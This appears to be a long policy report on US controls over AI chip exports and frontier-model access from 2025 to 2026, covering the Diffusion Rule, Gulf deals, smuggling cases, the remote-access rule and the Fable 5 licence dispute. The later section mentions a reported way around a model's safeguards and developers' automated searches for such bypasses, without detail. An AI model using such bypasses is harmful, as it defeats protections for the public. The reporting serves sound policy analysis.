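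The computing power needed for training is also a poor estimate of total demand. Once a model is in daily use, the computing power needed to answer questions grows with the number of users, and nobody in January 2025 could say how many there would be in three years. Countries could have met some of that demand through American cloud companies, but they would then have depended on those companies.

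### Announced, suspended and never enforced

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but BIS gave exporters until 15 May to comply, and operators until January 2026 to meet the main security standards. Companies that were ready could use the new exceptions immediately. The May deadline gave the incoming administration four months to decide what to do with the rule.

In mid-May, just before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, and promised a simpler one. It also adopted the allies' complaint, saying the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted by the research firm Kharon. Poland and the other countries that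 had bought chips freely before January could continue to do so, but countries on the 2023 list still needed licences.

The rule legally remained in place, although news reports described it as rescinded. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's audit office, the GAO, whether the May announcement was a rule that Congress had a right to review. Commerce told the GAO that it had only "initiated" a rescission and that the Diffusion Rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the GAO accepted this but found that the instruction not to enforce the Diffusion Rule counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, and BIS had not sent the instruction.

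BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in its remote-access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight, this removed the worldwide licence requirement, the exceptions for close partners and small orders, and the validated status for data centres. It also removed the control on model weights. The Vanguard USA reports that BIS said in the same document that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". No country used up an allocation and no exporter had to comply with the ceilings, so it remains debatable whether the ceilings would have slowed smuggling or sent buyers in the middle group to Huawei.

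## Chip exports from country deals to remote-use controls, May 2025–December 2026

### The Gulf agreements and the exports programme

When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, most countries could again buy AI chips without a licence. The Gulf states still needed one under the 2023 rule. They were planning some of the largest data centres outside the United States and China, and the Trump administration negotiated with them one at a time.

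That month the UAE and the United States agreed a framework for co-operation on AI and announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies building there. That yearly maximum would be ten times what the Diffusion Rule had allotted to an ordinary middle-group country over three years.

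The permissions that followed were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions that it described only in general terms. Microsoft said the same month that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under earlier licences and had permission to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. The 35,000 and 60,400 figures are upper limits, and outsiders cannot calculate how many chips have arrived in total because BIS keeps licensing data confidential.

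For other countries, an executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of US companies propose packages of chips, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. The government can support selected packages with loans and diplomacy. The packages must still comply with export controls, and no country gains a right to buy one.

In July 2026 BIS wrote the UAE's terms into regulation. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), kept the licence requirement for AI chips going to the UAE but lifted it for named recipients: the UAE government, G42, its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI). The rule sets no limit on quantity. Other companies in the UAE can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has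 30 days to decide, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026).

BIS justified the change partly by citing the UAE's export controls and the BIS officer who monitors trade there. It also cited the UAE's help in a recent military operation and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Few other states seeking the same treatment could match that investment, though they could adopt similar export controls.

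The approvals of G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless the two become "U.S. companies", although they can apply again through the ordinary process. G42 had already cut its ties with Chinese firms to obtain chips under President Biden. The simplest way for it to keep its access to chips is now to become a U.S. company. No nuclear supplier has asked a customer to change its nationality.

### A conditional route for China

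On 15 January 2026 BIS changed its policy on selling certain chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips had to be already on sale in the United States and have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies. It has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, and faster memory.

The text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), requires the seller to certify several things:

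- The total computing power of the product sent to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what the company has shipped to American customers since launch.
- The sale will not delay any American order or use up factory capacity needed for American customers.
- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and no such user will get remote access to them.
- The buyer has described its physical security and how it checks its own customers, and has listed any remote users based in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
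- If the buyer rents out the chips, nobody will transfer weights trained on them to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment, in the United States.

A company that had sold a million H200s in the United States could therefore apply to send up to 500,000 to China. The ceiling rises with American sales, so its purpose is to preserve an American lead rather than to keep China below some dangerous amount of computing power.

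The laboratory test is also limited, because it can show that a chip is no faster than the seller claims but not how the chip is used in China. The rule sets up no inspections there, so BIS has to rely on the buyer's honesty and whatever it can find out. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, and some limited shipments went ahead, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

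Buyers in China, which is under a US arms embargo, could thus read in a published list what they had to prove to buy American AI chips, while buyers in Saudi Arabia, a US partner, had to learn the terms in negotiation. China was not treated better overall, since BIS normally approved sales to Saudi Arabia and promised only to review sales to China.

Under the rule, BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies outside China. On paper, this gave Alibaba a better chance of a licence for H200s in Hangzhou than for the same chips in Malaysia, even though American officials could visit them more easily in Malaysia.

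### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Chinese companies obtained American computing power abroad in several ways, and only some of them were illegal.

A drafting gap gave Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries one way to buy the strongest chips. The Diffusion Rule had moved those chips under its worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, the separate provision on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still referred only to weaker chips. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the provision applied to the strongest chips as well. *The U.S. is closing a loophole that let Chinese firms buy Nvidia* (Tolomia, 2026) explains that licences follow the company's headquarters, wherever the buyer is located. It is unclear how many chips had gone through by then. One anonymous supply-chain source told Reuters that it could be hundreds of thousands, according to The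 Tribune's *US govt plugs gap in advanced chip exports to Chinese entities*.

Smuggling is better documented but harder to measure. Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) describes a US indictment alleging that smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers to dummy machines, so the real servers could be sent to China. An official who checks only the labels cannot tell whether the real servers are still there. Nuclear inspectors prepare for the same trick by measuring the material itself.

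The largest case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore that runs data centres in Malaysia. According to The Tech Portal, it bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports an allegation that it passed more than $7.5 billion of chip shipments to Chinese firms through subsidiaries. The alleged diversion exceeds the reported purchases, so the figures must cover different periods or transactions, or one of them is wrong. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is co-operating with US inspections. On 15 November it said it complied with all applicable laws, including US export controls, according to HeadTopics' *US tightens AI chip export rules*.

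Singapore's police and customs began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 over possible false declarations about servers, and US officials checked chips on site there that June. In 2026 Indonesian officials, acting on an FBI request, raided the company's subsidiary in Indonesia and found unused server racks without their processors. The chips were apparently never installed at that site, but the empty racks don't establish where the chips went.

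Renting chips remained legal until November 2026, as The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* notes, and demand from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent helped pay for the data-centre boom in Southeast Asia. Many of the customers that the US government now wanted to exclude had broken no rules, nor had the operators that served them.

### The rule of November 2026

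BIS announced its rule on remote access on 16 November. Nvidia had lobbied against it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on publication, 19 November. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", in line with an executive order. Its central provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 750 H100s, to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries besides Macau, including Cambodia, Haiti, Iraq and Lebanon.

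WilmerHale notes that the Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer import more than twice that amount each year without a licence. The comparison makes the new limit look stricter than it is, because the Diffusion Rule's allowance was for buyers outside the embargoed group and Chinese companies could not use it.

The limit applies to a data centre, or to a set of "linked" data centres that share work and data as a unified whole. Some examples, using H100s, show what it catches:

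| Arrangement | Computing supplied to Chinese companies | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| One company rents 700 of the 5,000 chips at a site | 11.1 million TPP | No |
| One company rents 400 chips at each of two linked sites | 12.6 million TPP | Yes |
| Three unrelated companies each rent 400 chips at one large site | 19 million TPP together, 6.3 million each | Unclear |
| One company rents 700 chips from each of five separate operators | 55.3 million TPP in total, 11.1 million per operator | Apparently not, unless the sites count as linked |
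| One company rents 400 of the 700 chips at a small site | 6.3 million TPP | Yes, under an older control |

The third row is uncertain because the rule is unclear on whether an operator must add separate restricted customers together, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), which advises operators to write down whatever method they use. The last row reflects an existing control on chips exported "for" a Chinese company. BIS now says this control has always covered a remote customer that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it invites companies that read it more narrowly to report themselves.

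The obvious way around the limit is to split a job among separate operators. This is inefficient for training a large model because chips in unconnected buildings exchange data too slowly, and connecting the buildings could make them count as linked. But a company that only runs finished models for its users can spread the work easily.

### Knowing the customer's customer

The chip seller must find out whom the data centre serves. It must obtain and keep information on how the operator checks its customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the operator can't or won't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Sellers can no longer defend themselves by saying they didn't know, as they often could when the only question was where the chips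 were being shipped.

The duty extends beyond the operator's own customers. If a Japanese company rents 1,000 H100s in Thailand and trains a model on them for a bank in Beijing, the computing counts as supplied for the bank. According to Holland & Knight, the preamble also covers a customer outside the embargoed group that merely provides models to a company inside it. A cloud operator would therefore need to know what its customers sell and to whom, which few cloud contracts require them to disclose.

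The requirement also applies after delivery. If a data centre lawfully bought its chips to serve European customers and later gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, BIS treats this as a new transfer that needs its permission, even though the chips have not moved. Whoever holds the chips is responsible, even if they took no part in importing them. Sellers that ship without a licence must warn their buyers of this.

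The rule exempts one kind of work, recommender systems, which need no licence if the supplier reports the arrangement and the system generates no new content. The same chips could rank videos and later train a language model, so the exemption depends on someone checking the workload, but the rule mainly requires a filing. Katten also found that the exemption conflicts with the regulation's preamble, under which operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence.

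Those 90 days are the transition period for data centres that already supply a "significant volume" of computing to companies from embargoed countries. They have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and a pending application isn't enough. The rule does not define "significant volume", though lawyers assume it means more than 12 million TPP. An operator that continues without a licence faces "future export restrictions". BIS cannot switch off chips that are already installed, so its practical threat is to withhold the next generation of chips. BIS will decide applications case by case, and operators have three months to get a decision, compared with the three years that the Chemical Weapons Convention gave countries outside it to join.

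### The licence requirement for five countries

The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips exported to, or transferred within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of their purpose or quantity. National Law Review (2026) lists the criteria: the effect on US security and foreign policy, how well the country's export controls work, and how far it co-ordinates enforcement with BIS. The last two depend on the government's conduct, so a Bangkok hospital that runs its servers properly may still have to wait for a licence because Thailand's export controls work poorly.

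About 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule leaves the following terms for the strongest chips, except where the table says otherwise:

| Recipient | Licence needed? | BIS's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre in Poland with ordinary customers | No | None needed |
| US-based company, or its subsidiary, in one of the five countries | No | The seller reports each month |
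| Any other company in the five countries | Yes | Case by case |
| UAE government and companies on the approved list | No | G42 and Core42 approved until April 2027 |
| Other companies in the UAE | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Countries listed in 2023 for security or missile concerns but not embargoed, such as Saudi Arabia | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Data centre anywhere that supplies over 12 million TPP to companies from embargoed countries | Yes | Case by case |
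| Company in China | Yes | Case by case for H200-class chips, otherwise presumption of denial |

A&O Shearman is the source for the presumptions. So on paper, a Saudi university has a better chance of a licence than a Singaporean one, although BIS listed Saudi Arabia for security reasons three years earlier.

BIS named the UAE in the new text because rescinding the Diffusion Rule would otherwise have ended the licence requirement for every buyer there. In July BIS had removed the UAE from the lists that triggered a licence and then relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement to keep one in place. That reliance is hard to reconcile with BIS's statement in November that nobody had ever enforced the rule.

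American companies in the five countries need no licence if the supplier files monthly reports on each shipment, covering the parties, their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. They are still subject to the limit on customers, so an American data centre in Malaysia needs permission to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company. The exemption has a security rationale, since the US government can punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. It also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, because they can fill a new data centre with chips while local competitors wait for licences. That advantage may not last, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions recent comments by the president about restricting US companies' data centres abroad.

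The rule also affects states that want to design their own chips. Factories must presume that any advanced processor they make is a controlled AI chip unless the designer has approval or can show otherwise. BIS narrowed the ways of showing otherwise and now requires a licence for every destination if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Israel is not on the list of five, and its designers cannot qualify as authorised, according to Holland & Knight, so they face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

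### The dispute over legal authority

BIS can license exports of goods, software and technology. Its older guidance treated renting out computing power as a service outside its control, and WilmerHale doubts that BIS has legal authority for every part of the new rule.

BIS's own actions support that doubt. It had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its authority to remote use through cloud services, and it would have had less need of the bill if it already had that power. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reported that the House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026. The bill has not become law.

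BIS avoids the difficulty by regulating the hardware. Its regulations define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end user or end use, so it can argue that a chip starts a new use when a Chinese company logs in. This argument works well when the exporter knows about the Chinese customer before shipping, but it is more strained for chips that a Malaysian operator lawfully imported years ago and has never moved. A court could accept the argument in the first case and reject it in the second.

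Officials in the administration disagreed about the policy. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which is an unusual disclosure for an agency to make about its own regulation. Anews reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had accused the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, of resisting tougher controls. Trump defended Lutnick and said he had been trying to avoid harming relations with China. The rule came out in the week of Trump's visit to Xi Jinping, and one market analyst called it a new bargaining chip. If that is right, a deal with China could loosen the rule as easily as a change in the evidence about smuggling could.

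Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to fit chips with a means of checking their location. The industry opposes it, and the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) objects to "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". Chipmakers have a financial interest in opposing the bill, since they would pay for the feature and might lose foreign buyers who distrust it, but their objection that the technology is unproven at scale deserves an answer. Unless the current Congress passes them, both bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

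### How the five countries have responded

None of the Southeast Asian governments has openly defied the rule. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply. According to The Vanguard USA, his ministry was already checking with customs whether imported chips had left the country, and he had said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysia has a lot to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021.

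Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her government did not want the country to be a hub for shipments to China and would scrutinise companies more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the effects.

They have reason to be careful, because BIS wrote that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and might respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. BIS did not define toleration. It also did not offer governments a hearing before acting, whereas a state accused of a nuclear breach can argue its case before the IAEA's board.

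Companies reacted faster than governments. On 26 November the Financial Times and others reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, could not confirm this, according to The Korea Times' *Singapore 'engaging' with local firms over US chip restrictions* (2026). The halt may last only until data centres learn how to obtain licences. If the reports are accurate, the first effect of the case-by-case policy was to halt shipments to all buyers in the four countries, including those BIS would approve. The rating agency Fitch expects data-centre investment across the region to slow and become more selective.

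Buyers who want to own chips are the hardest hit after those with many Chinese customers. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, named telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects as buyers in this group. He expects delays of months for companies with Chinese links. Lenders will not finance a building without knowing when its chips will arrive. Firms that rent from an American cloud company will be affected much less.

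### Singapore: 22% of the sales, 1% of the chips

Singapore's share of Nvidia's sales looks suspicious. The country of about six million people accounted for 22% of the company's chip revenue in 2025. But only about 1% of the chips are in use there, according to figures in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

Nvidia billed $22 of every $100 in sales to Singapore. If the 1% refers to all of Nvidia's chips, about $1 worth stayed in Singapore and the other $21 of the $22, or about 95%, went elsewhere. If it refers to the chips billed to Singapore, 22 cents' worth stayed and 99% went elsewhere.

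Neither figure measures smuggling. International companies often buy through a regional office and have the goods delivered to another country. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the vast majority of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Some of those sales could still conceal diversion, because officials have to reconcile records of a buyer in one country with records of a delivery in another. Investigators would have to trace the chips to their destinations to find out how many were diverted.

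The licence requirement does not cover most of that trade. It applies to chips sent to or within Singapore, so billing a server to Singapore does not trigger it if the server is built in Taiwan and delivered directly to Japan. A delivery to Malaysia does need a licence, but only because Malaysia is also on the list. The requirement reliably covers shipments that physically pass through Singapore's port and the 1% that Singaporean data centres, universities and companies use. Wong thought the effect on shipments in transit was manageable and was more concerned about these local users. His government says it tracks exactly how they deploy their chips.

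The strictest new paperwork in Singapore therefore falls on the chips its government can account for best. That is an argument against the rule's design, but only to the extent that Singapore tracks those chips as well as it claims. Megaspeed was a Singaporean company, and its case raises questions about how much the authorities knew about its servers after the servers left.

Wong has offered to help the United States check companies in Singapore. He said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against firms that use the city to get round them. In return, his government wants "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, met the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, on 17 November, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements.

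Singapore's home affairs ministry says the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigation despite repeated requests. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that Singapore also asked Supermicro, the American company it believes supplied the servers, and received very little in response. Teo acknowledged that law-enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information. BIS will still judge Singapore's licence applications partly on how well Singapore co-ordinates with it.

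### Customers or countries

Limits on customers restrict most compliant states less than country tiers do. Poland is the clearest example. The Diffusion Rule would have capped Poland's licensed buyers at 50,000 H100s for three years. Under the November rule, Polish data centres can buy as many chips as they like if they keep records on their customers and don't supply too much to companies from embargoed states. The rule also allows modest use by those companies, and an Iraqi university that needs 50 H100s can rent them from a large provider abroad without anyone applying for a licence.

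The rule still sorts the restricted customers by country, based on where a company or its parent has its headquarters. If a company needs more than 750 H100s, showing what it does with them lets it exceed the limit only if it persuades a licensing officer. BIS has reason to use headquarters because their location is usually a matter of record and the purpose of a computation is easy to misstate.

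The new rule is harsher on the five countries than the tiers would have been. Under the Diffusion Rule, a university in Singapore could have bought 1,700 H100s a year by signing a form, but it now needs a licence to buy even one. Singapore also had a published allocation under the Diffusion Rule. The new rule sets no quantity, no deadline for decisions and no conditions for removing a country from the list.

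BIS evidently did not trust customer checks to work where it thought diversion was most likely, and the evidence gives its suspicion some support. According to Hendrichs, most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies over the past two years passed through Southeast Asia. But investigators have also looked hardest there, and these cases do little to explain the treatment of Brazil. Even where the suspicion is justified, a country-wide licence requirement treats a research institute and a shell company alike until an official has read both applications.

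The UAE's terms show that BIS can distinguish between buyers. BIS keeps a public list of approved recipients in the UAE, and a company that is not on it can apply and expect an answer in about a month. The November rule creates no comparable list for companies from Singapore and the other four countries. If the talks between Teo and Kessler produce one, a compliant buyer could qualify once instead of applying for every purchase. By the start of December, neither government had published any terms.

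## Restricted access to frontier models, 2026

Until June 2026, the US government mostly left developers to decide who could use the models they host. Developers had already begun to sort their users because the newest models had become very good at finding software flaws. The same information that helps a hospital's security staff repair flaws can help a criminal break in.

### One model, two sets of model safeguards

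On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released two versions of one model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure, all members of Project Glasswing, its trusted-access scheme for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5 as the same model "with the safeguards lifted in some areas".

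Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the public version filters requests. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous tasks and adds classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and can block it. The classifiers block plainly harmful requests, ambiguous ones that could come from either an attacker or a defender, and some that are probably innocent. This last group is a safety margin, which Anthropic made wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that a user who gets slightly past the classifiers will usually reach only harmless material. An older model, Opus 4.8, handles the blocked requests.

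That margin hinders honest users. At launch, Anthropic said the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The share is probably much higher for people who work in software security, since most users rarely ask about it.

OpenAI adds checks on the user's account. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes classifiers that examine each answer as the model writes it. In riskier cases, the system pauses so that a larger model can review the conversation. Flagged activity can also lead to a review of the user's other conversations, which give more evidence of intent than a single technical question that either a burglar or a locksmith might ask. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly for the same reason. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of A100 computing, or about 80 years on one chip, to search automatically for general ways around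 its model safeguards.

Developers vet users before giving them the less restricted version. Organisations joining Glasswing must meet Anthropic's requirements, and OpenAI had a comparable scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for an earlier model, GPT-5.5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared it with selected partners first. RUSI adds that some security researchers do not understand what kind of access they have received.

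A developer, unlike a licensing officer, can judge each use as it happens and close the account of anyone who abuses it. But a classifier's only input is the conversation, so it cannot verify whether a request to test a bank's software comes from the bank. For the most sensitive work, developers therefore go back to sorting users by who they are.

### Who was admitted

Glasswing began in early April 2026 with about 50 organisations using an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in under two months. The count is Anthropic's own, but even a fraction of that number would allow many repairs that nobody could otherwise have started.

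Anthropic gave foreign users access to Mythos gradually. In mid-April it planned to give British financial institutions access within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). On 1 June Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would get access next. The following day Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations, in industries such as power, healthcare and communications, but declined to name them.

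Anthropic expanded access to Claude Mythos to critical infrastructure organizations in more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of 14 that the Financial Times got from an unnamed source: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. All but India and Switzerland were among the 18 close partners in the Diffusion Rule. The list may be incomplete, but it suggests that Anthropic, choosing for itself, divided countries in nearly the same way as the Biden administration had.

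No government gained a right to be on the list. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. According to a later report linked in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, Anthropic withheld a newer version, Mythos 5.1, from the institute, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations.

### The executive order of 2 June

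On the day that Glasswing expanded, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order instructs officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". The threshold for this designation is classified, so outsiders cannot check it.

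For such models, the order calls for a voluntary framework. Developers could ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and work with the government to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Officials had until 1 August to design the framework.

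The order states that that section does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. The order also has no provision for allied governments, although choosing a model's first users would in practice mean deciding which allies got early access.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the US government before the launch and received its approval, a person close to the company told Reuters (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn). Amazon researchers then reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, and the report reached officials. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

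Accounts of the letter differ on what Lutnick demanded. That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called it an order to "suspend all access" by foreign nationals, and many reports repeated the phrase. Bloomberg later obtained a copy. According to the passage quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic "must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or providing it to any foreign person. Mayer Brown's legal analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), also treats the demand as a licence requirement.

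Legally, Lutnick required licences for foreign use rather than banning it. The requirement took effect immediately and Anthropic had no licence, so the company had to stop serving foreigners until it got one. Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, so Anthropic had to guess what it would need to prove in an application.

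### Sorting people by nationality

Earlier AI controls sorted recipients mainly by where the goods were going or where a company had its headquarters, but the June letter applied to individuals. A "foreign person" includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, even someone living and working in the United States, as well as organisations incorporated abroad. The definition covered some of Anthropic's staff. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a rule could keep researchers from working on the problem the government wanted them to fix.

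Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Even a company that knew every account holder's citizenship would have had trouble. The National Law Review notes that requests also arrive through office software, automated agents and other companies' products. A Canadian employee of a Chicago bank might press a button in a sales program without knowing it sends a prompt to Fable 5. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans the letter did not restrict. Its other models stayed available.

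Nationality would have been a poor way to judge who was dangerous even if Anthropic could have checked it. The requirement covered a German engineer protecting a power grid but not an American criminal, and it treated German and Chinese citizens alike. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns the risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but he applied the requirement to the whole world.

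### From 15 June to 1 July

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and the two sides then talked daily. At the G7 summit in France that week, European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies, but RUSI says they did not discuss the directive. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a court on 23 June to overturn the directive.

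On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the institutions listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. In effect, access now depended on a person's employer rather than their nationality. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

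The second letter left Fable 5 restricted, so the version with fewer safeguards became available again first. That order makes sense if officials trusted a hundred known institutions more than they trusted a filter on a publicly available model.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and the next day Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide after 18 days offline. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that, in return for the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to contribute to standards for later models. It also promised government testers earlier access to some future models and their safeguards.

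| User | 9–12 June | 12–26 June | 26–30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institution on the approved list | Fable 5; some also had Mythos 5 | Neither | Mythos 5 | Both |
| Other US customer | Fable 5 | Neither | Neither | Fable 5 |
| Glasswing partner in an allied country | Fable 5; some may also have had Mythos 5 | Neither | Neither | Fable 5; Mythos 5 still under discussion on 30 June |

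The last entry shows how much influence the US government kept after it dropped the licence requirement. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still co-ordinating with the government to expand access to Mythos 5 to more domestic and foreign partners. A foreign partner could meet all of Anthropic's requirements and still have to wait for an informal understanding between the company and US officials.

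Anthropic also trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so legitimate users bear part of the burden of the settlement.

### The limit on GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. It had shown them to the government beforehand and, at the government's request, gave them first to a small group of trusted partners. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) puts the group at roughly 20 and says that the government approved each one. OpenAI says only that it shared the partners' participation with the government.

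OpenAI complied with the government's request, although no letter or licence compelled it to. The request was hard to refuse because two weeks earlier the government had shown what it could do to a developer that disagreed with it. When OpenAI announced its decision, it also objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It expected a general release within weeks.

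The terms were no clearer than Anthropic's, and TechSpot found it unclear what criteria the administration had set for customers. Officials were reportedly worried about attacks on critical infrastructure and misuse by hostile governments' forces. Those worries explain why the government might want a list of customers, but they don't explain how a Danish water company could get on it.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

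The June letter went further than the remote-access rule that followed in November, which at least involved chips that had crossed a border. Users of Fable 5 had received only text, and Anthropic's weights had stayed on its servers. Lutnick used a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that, according to an expert Reuters consulted, the department had never used before. He did not rely on the only US list entry for model weights, which came from the Diffusion Rule and was unenforced.

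US law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that answering a prompt is a release. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has said that potential access to a technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology itself, and a user of Fable 5 never sees the weights, the design or the source code. Mayer Brown notes that the older BIS opinions placing remote use outside export control were still on the agency's website.

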